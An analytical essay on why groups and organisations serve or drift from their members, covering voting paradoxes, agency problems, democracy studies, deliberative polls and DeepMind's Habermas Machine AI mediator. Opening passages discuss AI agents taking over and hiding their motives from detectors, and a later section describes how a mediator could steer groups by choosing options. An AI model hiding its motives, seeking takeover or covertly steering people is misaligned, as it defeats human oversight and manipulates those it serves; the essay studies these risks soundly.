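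About one person in five develops cancer at some point, although human cells have nearly identical genes and almost no way to survive outside the body. Bodies limit cancer by policing their cells. Many damaged cells destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of those that don't. Elephants, which have far more cells that could become cancerous, have about 20 copies of an important tumour-suppressing gene, compared with one in humans.

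Shear accepts the comparison. He has told critics online that organic alignment fails like cancer, whereas hierarchical alignment fails like a coup. He also says that organic alignment needs an immune system as well as cells that mostly try to stay aligned, and that an AI trying to take over everything has already turned cancerous. One critic replied that the immune system might be too weak if attacking is much easier than defending. Including an immune system makes Shear's proposal more realistic but also brings back the control he hoped to replace, since someone has to decide which agents count as cancer and be strong enough to stop them.

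The forum essay *superintelligence is cancer* cites the fact that living things consist mainly of ordinary cells rather than tumours as somewhat reassuring. But the bodies we see are those whose defences worked well enough for them to reproduce. Evolution could discard countless failures over hundreds of millions of years, while a society that builds powerful AI may not survive its first serious failure. Agarwal lists cancer, slavery and factory farming among the products of cooperative life. The essay adds that AI agents might improve at hiding their motives faster than others improve at detecting them.

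### Members who can leave

Working towards a shared goal can bring people together. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma into two groups and made them compete until they were raiding each other's cabins. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a broken-down truck, and hostility fell. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes an earlier attempt that Sherif abandoned because the boys wouldn't turn on each other, which makes the result less impressive. The staff strongly influenced what happened at both camps.

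People also tend to share a fate only up to a point. Passengers and crew all depend on their ship staying afloat, but when it sinks, some can get into lifeboats and others can't. *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people. About 61% of the crew survived, compared with 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children.

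In most human groups, some members can escape a failure that harms the rest. An executive can move to another firm while the workers lose their pensions, and a rich family can leave a country whose policies have ruined it. Unlike worker bees, people also have children of their own, and what is good for those children may be bad for their neighbours' children. But the freedom to leave protects people from groups that mistreat them. A society that stopped everyone from leaving in order to give them a common fate would remove one of the main reasons to treat them well.

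AI agents could share the fate of those around them even less. Krier pointed out to Shear that machines are very different from people, who can't copy themselves and will probably die if stabbed. Shear agreed that deleting one of many copies of a program does the program no meaningful harm. An agent with copies elsewhere could survive the collapse of a group that its human members depended on.

A few cancers have escaped in a similar way. One that spreads between dogs when they mate began in a single animal thousands of years ago, and its cells are still alive in dogs around the world.

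### Groups that last

Even if members can't leave a group, the fate they share may not be good for them. Selection between groups favours groups that survive and multiply, whether or not their members live well. Honeybee workers in summer typically work themselves to death within about six weeks. In autumn, workers drive the males out to die, because the colony has no use for them in winter. Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated in 2021 that the human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day. This does the cells no harm because, unlike people, they have no welfare to lose.

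Members can also serve a group's goals without sharing them. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) uses electricity grids as an example. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls, and each generator responds by producing more power. Together the generators keep the grid in balance, although none of them represents that goal. Prices coordinate buyers and sellers in a similar way. The parts of these systems don't need to understand, accept or care about what they achieve together. Good coordination is therefore poor evidence that members have adopted a common goal, or that the goal is good for them.

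What helps a society spread sometimes helps its people too. McKenzie argues that industrial capitalism spread around the world by outcompeting other ways of life, and that the results have been broadly good, above all because far more children survive. Farming, which spread thousands of years earlier, had worse results for many of the people who took it up. *Stature and Robusticity during the Agricultural Transition* (Mummert et al., 2011) reviewed studies of skeletons from around the world and found that people in many places became shorter and less healthy when they began to farm. But farmers had more children than foragers, and in time they took over most of the land.

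## How organisations come to pursue goals of their own

Farming spread at the expense of farmers' health without anyone deciding that it should. Modern organisations have written purposes and their members meet to decide what to do, but even a group of honest, rational people following sensible rules can commit itself to something every one of them opposes.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant is legally liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q).

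| | Valid contract (P)? | Broken (Q)? | Liable (P and Q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. The defendant owes nothing if the judges vote on the verdict, but has to pay if they vote on the premises P and Q and then draw the conclusion from those votes. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

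In one example, three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and each of them can bear the loss of pay. The first worker doubts only that the guard works, the second only that the danger is serious, and the third only that the loss is bearable, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the company follows the majority view on each one, it will buy the guard even though every owner opposes it.

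List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a rule must work for any combination of consistent opinions, give every member equal influence, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but concerns connected questions rather than rankings. Groups can avoid the problem by leaving some questions open, letting one person decide, or voting on the conditions first and accepting whatever conclusion follows.

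A group can serve its members better by overruling the conclusion most of them hold. Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when P and Q are both true, and each of 101 voters judges each of P and Q correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. If P and Q are both true, only about 36% of the voters (0.6 × 0.6) will accept both, so a majority vote on the conclusion will almost always wrongly reject it. If the group votes on P and Q separately, the majority will be right on both about 96% of the time, for the reason Condorcet gave. If P or Q is false, both methods nearly always reach the right conclusion.

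This defence works only for questions of fact whose answer is the same for everyone. A worker who can't afford to lose a pay rise isn't mistaken just because two colleagues can afford to.

### Group agents

Contradictions become harder to avoid as decisions accumulate. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose a third of its members want only the tax cut, a third want only the defence spending, and a third want both and would cut other spending to pay for them. A majority then supports each promise, but a majority also opposes the cuts. The party must either overrule one of these majorities or make inconsistent promises.

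People are unlikely to sign a contract with a party or company that regularly contradicts itself. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group that acts over time therefore needs some way to keep its judgments and goals consistent, so its position on a question can't always be whatever most members think. A group that manages this is a group agent, and outsiders can often predict its behavior better from its past commitments than from a poll of its members. People still do all the thinking and acting, so a group agent doesn't require a mysterious group mind.

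The argument is weaker when members notice a contradiction and discuss which judgment to give up, because they then choose the group's position knowingly, if reluctantly, rather than having a rule impose it on them. A group can also be an agent and still serve its members, as a cooperative could, so something else must cause an organisation's goals to diverge from theirs.

### Managers, lobbies and insiders

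The people who run an organisation usually know more about it than the people they are supposed to serve. Economists call the resulting conflicts agency problems. Suppose a manager who owns 1% of a company spends $1 million of its money on a private jet. The jet costs the manager $10,000 and the other owners $990,000. The other owners might object, but the manager can call the jet a business necessity, and the owners can't easily tell whether waste or bad luck caused a bad year.

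Rewarding people for results helps only if someone can measure the right results. The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff aggressive sales targets, and between 2002 and 2016 they opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Managers at each level kept passing the pressure down, though hardly anyone wanted the bank to invent accounts. The bank later paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations, and thousands of employees lost their jobs.

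Another cause is that small groups organise more easily than large ones, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a limit on sugar imports costs 100 million households $20 each a year and earns sugar producers an extra $1.5 billion. The country loses $500 million overall. But a producer who receives 5% of the benefit gains $75 million, and would willingly pay for a $1 million lobbying campaign alone. A household that fought the limit could save only $20, so it has good reason to leave the campaigning to others.

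Olson concluded that large groups mostly organise when they can force members to pay or offer them something extra, such as the cheap insurance that American farm organisations sold. But he underestimated how hard people will work for a cause. The civil rights and environmental movements grew large while offering few such rewards. His theory is better at explaining why policies like the sugar limit can last for decades with little public support.

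Even an organisation that starts out democratic can come under the control of insiders. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties because they believed in equality and should have been the hardest for a few people to control. He found that a few leaders ran them. A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials, who learn its procedures and control its money and newspapers, while most members are too busy to attend meetings. The officials come to depend on the party for their income and status, so they protect it even when doing so undermines its aims. Michels called this tendency towards rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

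The iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, describes an American printers' union with two parties, whose members regularly voted the governing party out of office. Its local branches were independent, its members knew each other socially, and a defeated leader could return to a trade that paid well. Lipset and his colleagues thought this combination was rare.

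### Corporations as superintelligences

The computer scientist Danny Hillis thinks that organisations such as governments and companies already are what people fear AI will become. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), he wrote that people designed these organisations to serve the common good, but did so imperfectly, so the organisations developed goals of their own. They still serve people to some extent, and the world couldn't feed itself without them.

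In *Emergences*, a discussion published by the online magazine Edge, Hillis (2019) described corporations and states as hybrids of people and information technology. He said they are superhuman in some ways and stupid in others, and that their goals don't fully match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers. For example, Facebook's business model helped conspiracy groups spread, although nobody at the company had decided that it should. Hillis added that corporations use AI mainly to pursue the goals they already have.

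He also described how technology can remove human judgment from an organisation. Employees could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but when software enforces it, they can't help a customer even if they want to. This is a problem for Rosenberg's hope that a system made of people will have human values at every level, because even if people in the system still hold those values, they can no longer act on them.

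Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist in the same discussion, questioned technology companies' defence that they are only doing what businesses have always done, but better. A company that pursues a flawed goal clumsily does limited harm, and the goal's flaws may become clear only when the company gets good at pursuing it.

Hillis cited the law of requisite variety, published by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in 1956, to explain why no individual can control such an organisation. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. For example, a heater can't keep a room at 20 degrees in summer because it can't cool the room. In Ashby's simplest case, using the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. A controller with 4 responses that faces 12 disturbances then can't reduce the number of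 possible outcomes below 12 / 4 = 3.

Hillis inferred that a chief executive or head of state can't control an organisation because it is so much more complicated than one person. That is right if control means deciding everything the organisation does, but people rarely need that much control. A court can dissolve a company without knowing what all its employees do, just as a passenger can stop a train without understanding its engine. People can also act through regulators, unions and courts, but these are complicated organisations too, and someone has to keep them serving the public.

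### Did people benefit?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied to Hillis that the political theorist David Runciman had made the same argument about corporations and states, tracing such agents back to industrialisation. In his later book *The Handover* (2023), Runciman compares states and corporations with AI. People built them as artificial agents that could outlive their makers, take on debts and make decisions that no individual could make. In his view they helped people become richer and live longer, but also made destruction possible on a new scale.

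Gopnik found the history reassuring. As these organisations grew, people became healthier and had fewer accidents, so she saw no principle that would make the organisations' goals conflict with people's. Hillis answered that whether they conflict depends on the balance of power. People can influence large corporations, but he thought technology had done more to help corporations coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them. Gopnik wasn't convinced that anything had changed, because Josiah Wedgwood was already monitoring the workers at his pottery works in the eighteenth century. Hillis couldn't say exactly when the balance would tip.

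The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that life expectancy, nutrition and height fell in England between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside for factories. He overstated the decline, since most estimates put English life expectancy higher in 1850 than in 1730, though it had stopped rising by about 1820 and was much lower in the industrial towns. Average height does seem to have fallen in the early and middle nineteenth century.

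Health in the towns later improved greatly. The historian Simon Szreter has argued that industrial cities began to invest heavily in clean water and sewers only around the 1870s, after reforms had given many working men a vote. If he is right, the long-run improvement Gopnik describes is real but came partly from the kind of shift in power Hillis had in mind.

Hillis was probably too pessimistic when he said in 2019 that the chance to tax corporations had passed. Two years later, 136 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. In 2025, however, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from important parts of it.

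### Democracy and income

The state is the most powerful organisation most people belong to, and democracy is the best-known attempt to make it serve them. Researchers have often compared democracies with other countries, but doing so is difficult. For example, countries tend to become democratic during economic slumps, so an ordinary recovery can look like a benefit of democracy.

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, dealt with this by taking each country's earlier income into account. They studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries that became democratic were about 20% richer per person after 25 years than they would otherwise have been, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Using regional waves of democratisation to separate the effect of democracy from other changes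 within a country gave a similar result. Democracies also seemed to invest more and provide better schooling and health care.

Later researchers reanalysed the same data. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrected for some known statistical biases and mostly found larger effects. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found a smaller average effect. He also showed that the original result from regional waves lost statistical significance when he dropped as little as 3–7% of the observations. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, allowed countries to respond differently to worldwide growth, and most of the effect disappeared.

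*What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* (Doucette, 2024) helps explain the disagreement. Even with data on about 180 countries going back to 1800, a standard analysis can reliably detect an effect only if democracy makes countries at least 16% richer. If the true effect is smaller, studies that find a significant effect will tend to exaggerate it.

| Study | Estimated effect of democracy on income per person |
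|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | About 20% |
| *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* | 16–26%, mostly about 25% |
| Eberhardt | About 10% |
| Doucette | About 9%, with the middle half of estimates from 5% to 13% |
| Pesaran and Smith | 4–6%, hard to distinguish from zero |

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, reached the opposite conclusion for 2001–2019. They estimated the effect of democracy using historical differences between countries, such as how many European settlers had died of disease there. By their middle estimate, one standard deviation more democracy reduced growth by 2 percentage points a year. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart, which implies that democracy slowed American growth by 6 points a year relative to China's, nearly the whole gap between their growth rates. They adjusted for starting income, but such a large effect is hard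 to believe, and they admit that none of their historical measures is ideal.

Democracy probably raised average income modestly in the late twentieth century, but the effect may have been close to zero. Average income also doesn't measure how a country's poorest members fared.

### Health and famine

The evidence on health is somewhat better. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, compared 15 countries that became democratic with weighted averages of 55 that stayed autocratic. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, leaving aside deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies. For someone who could otherwise expect another 55 years, that is about 20 more months. In a separate analysis, countries with more democratic experience had fewer deaths from non-communicable diseases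 and injuries, but the link disappeared when the researchers removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy.

The pattern is less clear for children. Most studies find that democracy reduces child deaths, according to *Democracy Matters for Child Health*, but Bollyky and colleagues cite at least four that found no clear link. They note that Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by ten years or more between 1996 and 2016 without being very democratic. All four received a lot of foreign health aid, which gave their governments another reason to improve people's health.

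The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a working democracy with a free press. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but elected ones can lose power over it, and newspapers warn them in time to act. China's famine of 1958–61 killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and at one point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. India's last major famine was in 1943, under British rule.

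Critics have proposed exceptions to Sen's claim, including Bihar in India in 1966–67 and Niger in 2005. Whether they are exceptions depends partly on how famine and democracy are defined. Sen himself pointed out a more serious limit. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it meant more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused in total. Chronic malnutrition rarely makes headlines or brings down a government, as famine can.

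### Whose wishes does American policy follow?

Democracies may still serve some members much better than others. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected polls on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked which were adopted within four years. When rich and poor disagreed, policy seemed to match what the rich wanted. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page added interest groups to the analysis and concluded that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence over policy, while average citizens had little or none.

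Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so few cases show which group the government follows. The two groups' support for the policies had a correlation of 0.94. Bashir (2015) used a simulation to argue that the 2014 method greatly underestimates the influence of average citizens, though Gilens disputed the simulation's design. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 policies, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those.

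Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found another problem. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points, and this can mislead.

| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the rich like it more) | 20% | 50% | 30% |
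| B (the rich like it more) | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C (the poor like it more) | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| D (the poor like it more) | 80% | 50% | 35% |

Policy B is more popular with both groups than policy A and more likely to pass, and the same is true of D compared with C. But across all four policies, support among the poor does not correlate with adoption, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data vanishes or reverses in the data as a whole.

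The example's numbers exactly fit a rule in which each point of support among the rich counts five times as much as a point among the poor, so the example doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?*, raised a similar point with Enns, whose own analysis shows that policies are more likely to pass when the affluent support them more than others do. Enns replied that politicians don't have detailed enough data to follow the difference between groups, so something else must explain the pattern. He thinks the data can't show whether some income groups have more influence than others. They do show that policy responds to the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

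Both sides accept that these polls provide little information about the very rich. Gilens's affluent group is centred on the 90th percentile of income, which was about $155,000 for a family in 2022, roughly what two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The polls also leave out proposals that never got far enough for pollsters to ask about them.

In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the request described the supporters as donors, senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend. Average citizens probably have influence over American policy, but people who give money find it easier to meet senior officials.

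### What makes organisations serve their members

The best evidence that votes matter comes from changes in who can use them. Brazil's old paper ballots were so hard to fill in that many poorly educated people cast invalid votes by mistake. Electronic voting machines, introduced in the 1990s, in effect gave these people the vote. The economist Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found that state governments then spent more on health care, and that less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies. He found no such changes among educated mothers.

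Votes also work better when people know what their leaders have done. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) studied Brazilian towns that the government had chosen by lottery for spending audits. Corrupt mayors were less likely to win re-election if the audit came out before the vote, especially in towns with a local radio station to report it.

Competition puts pressure on managers even where nobody votes. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from rivals who thought they could run a company better. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) found that the protected companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and became less productive. The owners lost from these changes, but many employees may have welcomed them.

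Competition can also harm the people it should help if they can't see what they are getting. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts on price, with little public information about the quality of their care. Carol Propper and her colleagues found that death rates after heart attacks rose where competition was strongest, while waiting times, which everyone could see, fell. After a reform in 2006, prices were the same everywhere and patients could compare hospitals on quality. Heart attack deaths then fell more in areas with more competition.

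Members who can't change an organisation may be able to leave it, but in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman warned that leaving can make the organisation worse, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railway could manage without them because the government covered its losses.

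## Deliberation and AI mediators

Members of a group can inform one another by talking before they decide, much as passengers who complain about a bad railway give its managers information that passengers who quietly leave don't. Discussion can also change people's views, while a vote takes them as they are. Supporters of deliberation hope that discussion will move people towards what is good for the whole group.

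### What discussion can add

Suppose the ten farmers talk before they vote on the dam. The nine who would gain may learn how much the tenth would lose. They also need to give him a reason to agree, and their own profits won't persuade him. Someone may then suggest that the nine compensate him, an option that wasn't on the ballot.

Speakers don't have to be sincere for this to work. A farmer who cares only about his own income still has to appeal to something his neighbours care about, and may have to make concessions to sound believable. The philosopher Jon Elster called this "the civilising force of hypocrisy". But the same pressure rewards people who are good at passing off their own interests as everyone's.

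### How discussion goes wrong

Groups often fail to share important facts. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems that a group can solve only by combining facts that different members hold. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 such studies. The groups talked mostly about what everyone already knew, and were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

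People also give in to pressure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People almost never made mistakes when they answered alone, but they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. They agreed with the wrong answer only about a quarter as often when one actor gave the right one. Status matters too. In mock juries that Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues ran in the same decade, men and people with prestigious jobs talked more and had more influence.

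When like-minded people talk, they tend to become more extreme, a pattern known as group polarisation. In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this with David Schkade and Reid Hastie by having 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members' views also moved closer to those of the rest of their group, even when they answered anonymously.

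This can happen without any bullying or dishonesty. Suppose six people each know two arguments about a dam that none of the others know. Five of them know only arguments for the dam, and the sixth knows only arguments against it. After everyone has spoken, each person knows ten arguments for the dam and two against. All six now have reason to support it more strongly, although people elsewhere may know just as many arguments against it.

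### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to avoid these problems. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and then bring some of those people together for a day or more. A committee with a range of views checks the briefing materials for balance. Participants talk in small groups led by moderators, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again.

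Eight electric utilities in Texas and nearby areas used this method between 1996 and 1998, each with about 175 to 250 customers. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that customers' values changed less than their preferences among energy sources. In Houston, the median customer was not willing to pay extra for renewable energy before the meeting, but was willing to pay an extra $6.50 a month afterwards.

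The Texas deliberative polls are some evidence that discussion makes people more willing to pay for something that also benefits others, but Lehr and colleagues warn that people spend less in practice than they say they will in surveys. In 1999 Texas passed a law requiring more renewable energy, and companies built over 1,000 megawatts of it within a few years. The polls surprised utilities and regulators and probably helped, though the National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* also credits cheaper technology and ranchers who saw they could make money from wind.

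A larger experiment tested whether the effects last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed 523 American voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals, and their average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of those. Republicans shifted by up to 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, as did Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The views of a control group of 844 people hardly changed.

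Ten months later, the participants had largely returned to their old views, and any change that remained disappeared when they were compared with the control group. But a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, which affected their votes. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the weekend's influence on policy views had faded. People willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics may also differ from other voters in ways that surveys don't measure.

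Fishkin and his coauthors reply that fading views don't matter much when a government wants advice, because the government can ask people what they think while they are well informed. That is reasonable, but it means deliberation helps mostly when someone acts on the result. A single weekend doesn't seem to give people lasting new goals.

In an earlier analysis of the Dallas event, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that hostility between the parties had also fallen. The Colorado groups were like-minded, whereas the Dallas groups were mixed and had moderators and balanced information. The design of a discussion seems to determine whether it divides people or brings them together, which gives its organisers a lot of influence.

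### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly usually meets over several months and writes recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had a judge as chair and 99 members chosen at random to reflect the population. After five weekends on abortion, 64% of the members who voted wanted it to be legal for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly may have been a good guide to what voters would accept, though the similar results don't show that it changed their minds.

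In 2019, France asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly. Their 149 proposals included lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, so they were willing to accept some inconvenience themselves. President Macron rejected the lower speed limit, and the government weakened many of the other proposals. The citizens later rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

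Assemblies also involve very few people. Fishkin describes a trilemma between mass participation, political equality and careful discussion. An election can provide the first two and a deliberative poll the last two, but it is hard to have all three. Some researchers think AI could make this easier by mediating for far more groups than human mediators could.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

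1. About five people each privately write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how he or she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft.
5. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements. The participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
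6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the participants rank those too.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. If majorities form a cycle, as they did with the three fruits earlier, it picks the statement with the strongest chains of victories over the others. It also prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

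DeepMind trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the second on participants' rankings of statements. The system is therefore optimized to produce statements that people will endorse.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and his coauthors formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

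The 155 outside judges in Tessler and colleagues' study found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those of human mediators. They found no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the paper's summary says the judges rated the machine's statements as fairer. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

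The criticism stage helped. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. The researchers had the machine ignore the criticisms in some cases to check whether people just liked whatever came last. Groups preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account.

Participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But groups seemed to converge just as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from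 AI.

To measure how much weight minority views had in the machine's statements, the researchers used another language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

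The researchers then recruited 200 people, representative of the British population, for an online citizens' assembly that met for an hour a week for three weeks, without expert testimony. Views shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
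| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though that could be due to chance. Some of these changes suggest more concern for others, but people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey. The researchers measured views just before and after the sessions, so it is unclear whether the changes lasted any longer than those in Dallas.

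Researchers have used the machine only in experiments, and no outside team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators.

### Is an agreed statement good for the group?

A group could endorse a statement because it is bland. Nearly everyone would agree that the health service should be well run, but that wouldn't resolve any disagreement about how to run it. The outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, so blandness doesn't seem to explain the machine's success in small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues later warned, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that blandness could become a problem in much larger groups.

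A statement could also win support by being persuasive. Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024) quotes Tessler as saying that the model was trained to mediate, not to persuade. But a model that learns from people's approval may still learn to persuade them if persuasive statements get more approval.

The researchers checked for this in the online assembly. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side shifted slightly more towards it, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. That is reassuring, but a sample of 200 people could easily miss a modest effect. The test also measured only how far a statement leaned for or against a proposal, so it may not have detected slanted wording or an omitted argument.

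The researchers suggest that different groups moved in the same direction because deliberation helped shared views emerge. But all the groups used the same AI mediator, so any bias in it could also have pushed them all the same way. A hundred human mediators would have different biases, which would partly cancel out.

Even sincere agreement may not be good for everyone. The machine doesn't check facts, so if all five people in a group believe something false, they may endorse a statement that repeats it. It also uses rankings, which don't record how much each person has at stake, so a revised statement about the dam could include a whole paragraph on the tenth farmer's objections and still recommend flooding his fields.

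### Who decides what the mediator is for?

DeepMind decided that its AI mediator should look for common ground. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that finding common ground also became the measure of success, which settled, before anyone had taken part, whether democracy should aim for consensus.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants had no control over the agenda. A language model wrote the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants also never argued with one another, though arguing is much of what deliberation is supposed to involve. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas himself thought people should be open to agreement but didn't require discussion to end in it.

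The designers answer some of these objections. They say common ground can include a clear account of people's disagreements, which may make a later vote or negotiation easier, and that writing in private can free people from worrying about how they look to others. They also say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to accept or reject, and that the machine should be one part of a larger process that selects participants carefully. Palomo Hernández accepts that groups could choose their own questions, so the agenda problem looks fixable. The lack of direct argument is harder to fix, because the method relies on private contributions.

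### How a mediator could steer a group

A mediator can change a group's decision without lying or miscounting votes, by choosing which options the group votes on. In the earlier example, three people's majority votes on fruit formed a cycle. A mediator who wants apple to win can offer them apple and orange, and one who wants orange to win can offer orange and grape. In both cases the mediator has chosen the winner, even though everyone votes honestly and a majority prefers that fruit to the other one offered.

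People using the Habermas Machine can rank and criticise the few statements they are shown, but they don't see the other drafts, the predictions of how they would vote or the data used to train the models. If an operator removed every draft that mentioned rent control, participants who hadn't thought of rent control would have no reason to suspect anything. Those who had thought of it could object in their criticisms, but they wouldn't know how many others had also raised it.

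Steering can also happen by accident. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three talk for five minutes about how to divide money among three charities. In the main experiment, 675 people did this with and without an AI facilitator. The groups' choices determined real donations, and groups that agreed more had more influence.

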